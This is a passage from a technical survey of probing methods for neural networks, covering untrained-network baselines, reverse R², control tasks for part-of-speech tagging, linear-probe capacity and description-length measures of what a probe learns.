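Probes can read carries in large language models too. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) used linear probes on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to read the layout of the sum from early layers, and column sums and carries from the middle ones. This order suggests that the middle layers gather or combine the digits, but it does not suggest that they compute the carry separately.

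In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) probed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of up to six digits. Linear probes decoded carries with similar accuracy in every layer, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. Patching never produced the expected answer on 64 pairs of sums chosen so that flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases on the final model and 1.6% on an earlier version.

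Dalton suggests that the model may spread the computation over many places or represent the carry nonlinearly, but acknowledges that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places. Alternatively, the digits may be readable in every layer, and the probe may add them up itself. That would explain why the probe's accuracy hardly changes with depth, and why intervening along its direction has so little effect on the answer.

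## Synthetic tasks with known hidden variables: trained and untrained networks compared

A raw-input baseline shows whether a probe could have computed the carry straight from the digits. But a probe on a hidden layer can also combine hundreds of nonlinear functions of the input, and some weighted sum of them may come close to the target even if the layer's weights are random. The raw-input baseline can't detect this, so researchers need the untrained-network baseline to measure how much of a score comes from it.

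Synthetic data suit this comparison because the experimenter generates each example from known latent variables, gives the network only the finished example, and uses the true values to score the probe. Two experiments from 2026 used such data with MLPs. One compared trained and untrained networks at widths from 4 to 1,024 units. The other compared hidden layers only with the raw input, which makes its main result harder to interpret.

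### Two numbers behind 256 waves

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, started each example from two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, which they drew at random between −1 and 1. Together the two numbers give a point z in a square. A fixed formula turned the point into 256 inputs:

xⱼ = cos(wⱼ·z + bⱼ)

The values of wⱼ and bⱼ were random but stayed the same for every example. Each input is therefore the height, at the point z, of a different wave running across the square. The network received the 256 heights and never the point itself. It had h ReLU units and h outputs:

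f = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Kutluozen and colleagues left some copies of the network at their random starting weights and trained the others for 2,000 steps, together with a linear readout trained to recover z₁ and z₂ from f. They then fitted linear probes to predict z₁ and z₂ from f in every network. They call the score forward R² because the probes predict the latent variables from the activations.

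A high forward R² is expected in the trained networks, because they were trained to allow a linear readout of z₁ and z₂. In the random, untrained networks, forward R² rose smoothly with width and was close to 1 at about 100 units. Beyond that width, a researcher could not tell trained from untrained networks by their probe scores alone.

### Why a random layer is readable

For example, suppose a network has a single input z, and each hidden unit computes ReLU(z − b) with its own random b. The unit's output is zero up to b and rises linearly after it. A weighted sum of many such units is piecewise linear and can change slope at each b, so a probe can closely fit almost any smooth curve. The exclusive-or network needed only two units because someone had chosen them well. A random layer needs many units so that some of the slope changes fall near every place where the curve bends.

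In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) turned this idea into a practical, fast substitute for kernel machines, which make predictions from the similarity between pairs of examples. They passed data through fixed random functions and trained only a linear model on the results. *On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) proves that random ReLU units can approximate any continuous function under fairly mild conditions. The 256 waves are random features too, so a linear probe should also do very well on this experiment's raw input.

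Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of the result for probes. Suppose a latent variable equals an average over all possible random units, with each unit's output multiplied by a suitable weight. A layer of d random units is a sample from these possibilities. A probe that uses the suitable weights, divided by d, then computes a sample average, which gets closer to the true value as the sample grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe has a squared error of at most ε once

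d ≥ kK²B²/(εδ)

Here k is the number of latent variables, K is the largest output a unit can have, and B measures how complicated the latent variables are when built from units of this kind. Halving the permitted error doubles the width the formula requires.

Much depends on B, which can be very large for targets that aren't smooth. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) shows that approximating even a single ReLU neuron with random features can take exponentially many features or exponentially large weights, although ordinary training learns such a neuron fairly easily. An untrained network's value as a baseline can therefore range from almost perfect to useless depending on the target, and theory rarely quantifies it for a particular case.

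*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) compared probes on trained and untrained networks that classify events in particle detectors. Probes on the untrained networks did far better than a naive classifier. Training improved the scores further, but it helped ResNet more than PointNet, whose random layers were already very effective on one of the tasks.

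### Predicting the layer from the latent variables

Kutluozen and colleagues borrowed a test from neuroscience to separate the trained networks from the random ones. Researchers often judge a vision network as a model of the brain by how well its units predict the activity of neurons. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, also tested the reverse, how well neurons in a macaque's visual system predict the network's units. Networks that explained about half of the neurons' variance often had units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between monkeys worked about equally well in both directions. Kar argues in York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) that a network that fails the reverse test is not a good hypothesis about the brain.

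Kutluozen and colleagues put the latent variables in place of the neurons. They fitted the best linear prediction of the activations f from z and calculated

reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

E is the average over examples. The numerator is the variance that the latent variables leave unexplained when W and μ are chosen to minimize it, and the denominator is the layer's total variance. Reverse R² is therefore an average of how well the latent variables predict each unit, weighted by the unit's variance.

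A layer can have a perfect forward R² and a low reverse R². Suppose a latent variable z is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a layer has two units that output z and z². A forward probe can recover z exactly from the first unit and ignore the second. The second unit's output depends entirely on z but is uncorrelated with it, because z² is the same for z and −z, so a linear prediction from z explains none of that unit's variance.

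| Outputs of the two units | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z and z² | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1 |
| z and 3z² | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |

The ceiling is the highest reverse R² possible given how the layer's variance is distributed across directions. A linear function of k independent latent variables can vary along at most k directions, so it can't explain more variance than the layer's first k principal components, the k directions with the most variance. Dividing reverse R² by the ceiling gives the share of this attainable variance that the latent variables explain.

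The second test, spectral concentration, uses only those leading directions. Kutluozen and colleagues rescale them to equal variance and calculate how much of each is linear in the latent variables. In the last row of the table, the direction with the most variance is 3z², which has no linear part in z, so the score is 0.

Their third test is out-of-distribution transfer, which checks whether the probe works on a kind of data it wasn't fitted on. In the simulation, they fitted the probe on points within 0.8 of the centre of the square and scored it on the rest. A probe that approximates z by combining curved functions may fit the middle of the square but be inaccurate near the corners.

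All three tests compare a layer with what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, a layer whose activations are a linear function of the latent variables plus a small remainder. This condition is much stronger than linear decodability.

### The same probe score for three networks

At a width of 1,024, only the probe scores were identical. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which pulls all weights towards zero during training.

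| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

In the network trained with weight decay, two directions held 99.57% of the variance in the activations, and a plot showed the square region of latent values as a flat sheet. In the random network, the two leading directions held about 25%, and the square was bent into a saddle. A linear probe can read the position on either surface because it does not use the direction in which the saddle curves.

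Kutluozen and colleagues expected the random network's reverse R² to approach 0 as the layer got wider. It levelled off near 0.2 instead, which they attribute to the limits of ReLU networks of finite width. A simpler explanation is that reverse R² is an average over units, and adding more random units of the same kind doesn't change what the average unit is like. The value was similar for the network's input, where a linear function of z explained 24.5% of the variance of the 256 waves.

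Reverse R² was the only test that clearly separated all three networks at this width. The random network did fairly well on spectral concentration and transfer. Because its ceiling was only about 0.25, it reached roughly four-fifths of what was attainable, so a high share of the ceiling is weak evidence of training.

They also checked that the trained network was not linear, since even a linear map of the 256 waves can reach a reverse R² of 0.90. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active, so a linear network has only one pattern of active units. The trained network had an average of 1,988 patterns over 2,000 test points.

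### What weight decay removes

The two trained networks differ because a readout with two outputs can respond to only two of the layer's 1,024 directions. Activations can vary along the other 1,022 without changing the output. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) divides a layer into the part that the readout uses and the part that it ignores. Without weight decay, training need not remove variation in the ignored part, because it doesn't affect the error. With weight decay, that variation increases the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution has none. Weight decay also makes a layer less likely to store the latent variables in low-variance directions, because the readout would need large weights to amplify them.

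Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, proved this for a simplified network whose last-layer activations can take any values. Their experiments included MLPs with layers of 256 units that learned to imitate robot controllers. The activations kept many dimensions without weight decay, but a small amount of weight decay made them collapse to as many dimensions as the network had outputs, which was two or three.

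Rangamani and Unal (2026) found in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* that the same thing can happen below the last layer in eight-layer MLPs. One of their networks predicted four measurements of how long a program takes to run. The measurements were so closely related that they amounted to a single quantity, and the later layers kept only one dimension. Too much weight decay made predictions worse.

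In these studies, the layers collapsed onto the quantities that the networks were trained to output, which in the simulation were the latent variables themselves. If Kutluozen and colleagues had trained the same network to output only the product z₁z₂, weight decay would have favoured the product, and reverse R² for z₁ and z₂ could have been low even with perfect predictions. The value of 0.9935 shows that the test detects a linear world model when there is one, but it is little evidence of how often training on other tasks produces one.

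### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to six vision transformers, large image models that other groups had trained. They drew 20,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. The latent variables were the figures' 12 position coordinates. For one model, DINOv3-B/16, they also report two baselines, one from an untrained network and one from the raw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

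| Probed data | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, pretrained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3-B/16, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Pretraining made a large difference compared with random weights, and the difference was much clearer in reverse R² than in forward R². All six pretrained models scored higher on reverse R² than their untrained versions, by 0.145 to 0.235. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models lie between a random feature map and a linear world model.

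A linear probe, however, read the positions better from the raw pixels of the small images than from the pretrained model, and the positions explained about as much of the variance in the pixels as in the model's activations. Part of the gap between the pretrained and random models may therefore come from information that random weights scramble and pretraining preserves. Transfer between the two drawing styles is better evidence that pretraining added something. Probes fitted on one style and tested on the other reached an average correlation with the true positions of 0.65 for DINOv3-B/16 and 0.23 for its random version. For CLIP, which learned from images with captions, the difference was much smaller, with 0.34 for the pretrained model and 0.31 for the random one.

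The untrained baseline also depended on how the probe was fitted. The probe used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With a fixed penalty, the random DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of only 0.33. Its activations had much less variance than those of the pretrained model, so the probe needed larger weights and the penalty hurt it more. Tuning the penalty separately for each network doubled the random network's score to 0.66, so a probe fitted badly to the untrained network would exaggerate the effect of training.

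The random network had the higher reverse R² on some simpler image sets. On 3D Shapes, which shows a single object against a plain background, DINOv3-B/16 had a forward R² of 0.96 with or without pretraining, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the pretrained model, 0.67 for the random one and 0.84 for the raw pixels. In such images, a few latent variables account for most of the variation between pixels, and they also account for much of the variation in the activations of a random network that stays close to its input.

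For this reason, Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen latent variables. A low score rules out such a model, but it doesn't show that the variables are missing or badly represented, because a network that encodes them faithfully along a curve will also score low. They doubt that general-purpose models should be expected to score high, since representing more than any one list of variables helps a model serve many uses. Among the DINOv3 models, the larger ones had better forward scores and lower reverse scores.

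### Percolation data: latent variables in nested groups

The wave experiment trained its network to predict the latent variables themselves. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) instead trained MLPs to predict a single number that combined many latent variables, then looked for the individual variables.

Their data come from percolation theory, the study of clusters that form when sites on a grid are switched on at random. At a critical density, clusters of every size appear, many small and a few enormous. On a grid with many dimensions, paths through a cluster almost never loop back on themselves, so each cluster branches like a tree. Brill and Carlson argue that natural data have a similar structure, with a few common topics, many rare ones, and finer distinctions within each.

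To add a hierarchy, they build each cluster by joining its points in random order. Whenever two groups join, the merged group gets a latent variable of its own, with a value drawn from a normal distribution. Single points have one too. The target y for a point is the sum of the values of all the groups that contain it, divided by the square root of the number of those groups:

y = (z₀ + z₁ + … + z_d) / √(1 + d)

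Here z₀ is the value for the whole cluster, z_d is the value for the point alone, and the rest are the values for the groups in between. For example, in a cluster of three points where A and B join first and C joins later, the values might be 1.0 for the whole cluster, −0.4 for the group of A and B, 0.6 for A, −1.1 for B and 0.3 for C.

| Point | Sum of values | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.2/√3 = 0.69 |
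| B | 1.0 − 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.5 | −0.5/√3 = −0.29 |
| C | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1.3/√2 = 0.92 |

The real clusters are much deeper. A random point in a cluster of s points goes through about √(πs/2) mergers, which is about 560 for the 200,000 points of the single-cluster dataset. The second dataset started with 2 million points in many clusters and keeps only the clusters with at least 500 points.

The network receives only a point's position, as 100 coordinates. Brill and Carlson place the points by a random walk that starts at one point and takes a random step to each of its neighbours in the tree. Points that share many groups therefore tend to lie close together, so a point's position gives some information about its groups.

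### How well the network predicts the target

The MLPs had three residual blocks, which add their results to the incoming activations instead of replacing them:

x′ = x + W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The running total x is called the residual stream. For the single cluster, it had 256 numbers, and each block had 1,024 hidden ReLU units. For the dataset with many clusters, it had 512 numbers, and each block had 2,048 hidden units.

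Brill and Carlson compared the networks with ridge regression and with a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the closest known point and copies its target.

| Method | R², one cluster | R², many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| MLP | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Ridge regression did much worse than the MLP, so the task needs nonlinear computation. The MLP matched the nearest-neighbour score, which Brill and Carlson treat as an estimate of the best performance achievable in practice. The nearest-neighbour method reaches that score without using latent variables or adding anything up, because neighbouring points share most of their groups. An MLP that learned to interpolate between nearby training points could do as well for the same reason, so an MLP needs little information about the hierarchy to perform at this level.

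### Probing for each group's value

Brill and Carlson fitted a separate linear probe for every fifth level of the hierarchy, from 0 to 200. Each probe predicted the value of the group that contained a given point at that level. They left out groups with fewer than 150 points and calculated the error for each remaining group on held-out data.

They sorted the groups by the ratio of group size to the square root of cluster size. In the single cluster, for example, a group of about 4,500 points has a ratio of 10. The probes' error fell as this ratio rose, roughly following a power law. A group's level in the hierarchy predicted the error less well.

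At every group size, the probes had lower error on the network's activations than on the raw input, and lower error on the hidden units inside the blocks than on the residual stream. The difference between the activations and the raw input was largest for small groups. Brill and Carlson suggest that large groups are easier to read from the positions directly and need less nonlinear computation.

Brill and Carlson's probes gave very similar errors in all three blocks, whereas Alain and Bengio's probes of digit classifiers mostly improved from one layer to the next. Brill and Carlson also probed for partial sums, which should become easier to read in later blocks if the network adds up the hierarchy level by level, and again found no trend. They conclude that the network may not organise the latent variables by layer in any interpretable way.

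### What an untrained network would add

Brill and Carlson's comparison with the raw input shows that the hidden layers make the latent variables easier to read, but it can't show that training is responsible. A probe on the raw input combines 100 coordinates, while a probe on the hidden units combines 1,024 or 2,048 nonlinear functions of those coordinates. The wave experiment shows how much a linear probe can gain from such an expansion when the weights are random. Width could also explain why the hidden units gave better results than the residual stream, which is a quarter as wide.

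An untrained network's performance here is hard to predict. Random features work best on smooth targets, but a group's value is constant inside the group and jumps at its border. With 100 input dimensions, a random layer might need far more than 2,048 units to represent those borders. The gain was largest for small groups, which have the most intricate borders, and this is slight evidence that training contributed. But small groups also had the most room for improvement over the raw input.

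The baseline would require only a few copies of the same MLP with different random weights, and a ridge penalty tuned separately for each, given how a fixed penalty affected the DINOv3 comparison. If the untrained copies came close to the trained network, the result would mostly be due to the wide ReLU layers, whereas it would be due to training if they did no better than the raw input.

Neither result would show that the network uses the latent variables to predict y. Brill and Carlson describe their probes as correlational and say that testing specific hypotheses will require interventions, which they did not run. Their formula allows an unusually exact test. For a point that belongs to 100 groups, raising one group's value by 1 should raise the target by 1/√100, or 0.1. If the network computes its output from the decoded values, changing its activations so that one decoded value rises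 by 1 should also raise the output by 0.1.

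## Part-of-speech tagging: measuring what the probe learns by itself

An untrained-network baseline keeps the labels and replaces the network's weights with random ones. Researchers can instead keep the trained network and give the probe random labels. The network can't have learned labels that were assigned at random after its training, so the probe has to learn them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed this idea using part-of-speech tagging, the task of giving each word in a sentence a grammatical label such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb".

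They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence by 1,024 activations. Its embedding layer gives a word the same activations wherever it occurs, while the two layers after it also take the rest of the sentence into account. Most of the experiments used the first of these two layers.

### A random tag for every word

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as "dog", and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each word type and gave it to every token of that type. If they drew "past-tense verb" for "dog", "dog" had that tag in every sentence.

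They tied the tags to word types because real tags work much the same way. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag. The control task measures how well the probe can do exactly that. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

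A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. In the control version, each word type was again randomly assigned to point always to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The bilinear probe used for this task, in place of the linear one, scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together with learned weights.

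| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

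The three probes scored almost the same on real tags. But the MLPs learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's score is better evidence, although it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. On dependencies, one of the MLPs was more accurate on random answers than on real ones.

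### Which restrictions helped

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer was among the most effective. An MLP with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 still got 97.2% of the real tags right, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Making the linear probe compress the activations into 10 numbers lowered its control accuracy to 64.0%, but lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.2 points. Ten numbers seem to be enough to separate parts of speech, whereas random tags require the probe to tell individual words apart.

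Training on 1% or 10% of the sentences also made the tagging probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. On dependencies, training on so few sentences lowered accuracy too much. Weight decay improved selectivity at the right strength, which took some searching to find. Stopping the training early hardly affected tagging but made the MLPs more selective on dependencies.

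Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, switches off a random share of a probe's units at each training step. It helped the bilinear probe, whose selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. But with 40% dropout, the control accuracy of the one-layer tagging MLP rose from 92.8% to 93.4%. Hewitt and Liang found this surprising and did not test why it happened. A likely explanation is that dropout discourages a probe from fitting patterns found only in the training set, whereas words keep their random tags in the test sentences. A layer of 1,000 units also has room to store each word's tag in many places, so losing some of them at random does little harm.

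### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

Thomas Cover proved a theorem in 1965 that gives the capacity of a linear probe exactly, for two labels. Take m points with n coordinates each, in general position, which means that any n of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᵐ ways to label the points "yes" or "no". *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the number of these labellings that a weighted sum with its threshold at zero can produce:

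C(m, n) = 2 · [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose n−1) ]

A bias acts like one more coordinate that always equals 1, so a probe on d units has n = d + 1. The exclusive-or example has four inputs of two bits each, so m = 4 and n = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. These 14 are all the functions of two bits except XOR and XNOR.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. Every labelling that was possible before the new point arrived can be extended in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways if the boundary between "yes" and "no" can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny rotation then puts the point on either side. Passing through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so

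C(m+1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n−1)

Dividing C(m, n) by 2ᵐ gives the chance that a linear probe can fit a random labelling. This equals the chance of getting fewer than n heads in m − 1 fair coin tosses, so it is exactly one half when m = 2n. For a layer of 1,024 units, like ELMo's, n is 1,025.

| Examples | Chance that a linear probe can fit random labels perfectly |
|---|---|
| 1,025 | 100% |
| 1,900 | 99.97% |
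| 2,050 | 50% |
| 2,200 | 0.07% |

A linear probe on d units can fit almost any labelling of somewhat fewer than 2d examples, but almost no labelling of somewhat more. According to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), the largest number of randomly labelled points that a linear rule can separate is, on average, twice the number of dimensions. With 4,096 activations, a common size in language models, a probe can fit about 8,200 random labels, so a perfect training score on a few thousand examples is not evidence that the activations encode part of speech.

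Real activations are rarely in general position. When they are not, fewer labellings are possible, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out, and the exact number is harder to calculate. For example, if the activations all lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, the limit would be about 100 examples however many units the layer had.

Hewitt and Liang's training set had about 950,000 word tokens, more than 460 times the limit for ELMo. If each token had been given an independent random tag, the linear probe could not have come close to fitting all the tags. It reached 71.2% because it had to learn only one tag per word type, and a few common words make up much of any English text.

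### What held-out data fixes

Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has only memorized its training labels. If each token were assigned its own random tag, a probe that fit the training set perfectly would still score at chance on new tokens.

A probe can memorise the control tags and apply them to new sentences, because most of the words in those sentences also appeared in training. It has to guess only for the remaining words, so control accuracy can exceed 90% on held-out text. Under a stricter split that held out whole word types, control accuracy would fall to chance, because each type's tag is drawn independently.

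When the probe can compute the target itself, even the stricter split doesn't show whether the network had computed any part of it. A linear probe with the right weights for a carry will be correct on sums that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy on held-out data shows only that it has learned something general.

### Simple probes or strong ones

Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. On this view, researchers should choose a probe that can learn little by itself, so that they can credit a good result to the representation. Hewitt and Liang accepted that the MLP probes found information about dependencies that the bilinear probe missed, and they did not insist on linear probes.

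Pimentel and colleagues wanted the strongest probe available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in a layer. They also objected that the control task removes all ambiguity from language, since "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. The best possible probe for this task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words that way.

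The two sides also disagreed about what the MLP's errors meant. Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected that it was combining two separate cues, plural endings and proper names, in a way that ELMo did not. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the MLP was more accurate overall, so it would mislead researchers less often.

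Instead of randomising the labels, Pimentel and colleagues proposed degrading the activations. Their "control function" c replaces a word's activations h with something that depends only on the word type, such as a standard word embedding. The gain is the information about the target T that this removes:

gain = I(T; h) − I(T; c(h))

For English, the activations of the language model BERT gave an estimated 0.16 bits more information about the tag than fastText embeddings did, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The researchers tested eleven languages and found a positive gain in only five. For the type of dependency between two words, the gain was positive in all eleven, but at most 12% of the uncertainty. They concluded that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a model has learned about context, because the word alone usually settles the answer.

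Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They split the probe's average log loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; h) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the target, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities, q, are from the true ones, p. The loss can therefore be low because the layer has a lot of information or because the probe is good at extracting it. Since KL(p ‖ q) is never negative, a better probe can bring the estimate closer to the amount of information in the layer but can't push it above that amount. The formula is thus consistent with Pimentel and colleagues' argument, but it also shows that a comparison between two layers can be misleading if the probe extracts a larger share of the information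 from one than from the other.

Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that random labels and degraded activations have nearly the same theoretical error. They reported that the two methods rank probes very similarly, but their data are less convincing. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They considered this high because accuracy and log loss were about as weakly correlated.

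### Counting the cost of the probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a way to avoid choosing a probe size. They allow large probes but penalize the effort needed to get a good result.

Suppose two people have the same activations but only one has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she could encode a label to which the probe gives probability p in −log₂ p bits, so labels it predicted confidently and correctly would need almost none. But he doesn't have the probe, so she must also use bits to convey it.

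In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. If there are K possible labels, t₁ of them are in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one, the total length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

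With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, a first block of 100 takes 100 bits to encode. If the probe has learned the rule from that block and gives the correct value of each later label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 labels need 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the labels are random, the total stays at about 1,000 bits. A pattern that takes many examples to learn gives a total between the two.

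The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(label | activations) ]

Here α is a probability distribution over the weights that both people agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how much information is needed to describe the probe. It is small if few weights have to move far from the values that are likely under α or be specified precisely.

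Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large MLP. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits if all 45 tags were treated as equally likely. On the embeddings, the MLP was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word and a real one sometimes depends on the sentence. The code for the random tags was still much longer. The training method for the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable size by hand. For probes trained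 on the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on the embeddings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags at eight of those sizes, while code length was shorter for the real tags at all ten. Retraining the probe from a different random start could reverse the order of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

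A short code doesn't show that the network made the target easy to learn. A carry follows such a simple rule that its code would probably be short on the raw input bits too, so a researcher also has to calculate the code length for the input.

### Usable information as the other reply

Xu and colleagues defined usable information relative to a chosen family V of probes, so the choice of probe, including its size, is part of the question. Choosing V amounts to a hypothesis about how the layer stores the target, for instance linearly. Pimentel and colleagues' strongest probe and Hewitt and Liang's simple one then measure different quantities, so one can be high and the other low without contradiction.

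*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. A target can be easy to predict from the activations even when the activations are hard to predict from the target. For linear predictors, comparing forward and reverse R² measures this difference.

Unlike description length, usable information doesn't reflect how many examples a probe needs to find the best member of its family. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the error that results from having limited data. For a family of linear probes with limited weights, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The guarantees are weaker for large, flexible families. Description length also depends on the choice of family, as *Conditional probing* notes, because someone still has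 to decide what kind of probe to train and how to encode its weights.

*Conditional probing* used the definition to settle a question about ELMo's two upper layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged slightly better from the first layer, with 97.2% against 96.6%, but it was more selective on the second, with 31.4 against 26.0. They suspected that the first layer's advantage came from word identity, which is easier to read closer to the embeddings. To test this, the researchers behind *Conditional probing* gave the probe the embedding B as well and measured how much the layer further lowers H_V, the lowest log loss that the family can reach:

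I_V(h → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, h)

Subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score gave the first layer 0.20 bits of extra information about coarse part-of-speech tags and the second layer 0.16. When the probe was also given the embedding, the values were 0.22 and 0.20. For finer tags, the gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.01. Much of the grammatical information that the second layer seemed to lose was therefore information about word identity.

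### Control accuracy depends on the layer too

The same results show a weakness of control tasks. A probe has to learn the random tags itself, but it can do so only if the layer's output lets it identify the word. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the same MLP got 96.3% of the control tags right on the embeddings, 91.9% on the first layer and 89.4% on the second, even though its ability to memorise had not changed.

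Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, showed this with GPT-2, a language model, and a copy of it with random weights. They compared linear and MLP probes with a method that has no separate probe. It places a sequence of learned vectors before the text so that GPT-2 predicts the tag as the next word.

| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 |
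|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| MLP probe | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

If control accuracy measured only the method, the two columns would match. Prompting also had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe, so it was the worst choice by Hewitt and Liang's standard. But prompting learned the least by itself, judging by accuracy on real tags with random weights. It scored 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP scored 47.9%.

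Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same layer, because higher selectivity in one layer than another can mean either that its grammatical information is more accessible or only that words are harder to recognise from it. The choice between linear and nonlinear probes also matters outside language, for instance when probing a model trained on Othello games.

### Controls for position and for surface text

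Word type is the obvious shortcut in part-of-speech tagging. Studies of large language models in 2026 had to build their controls around other shortcuts.

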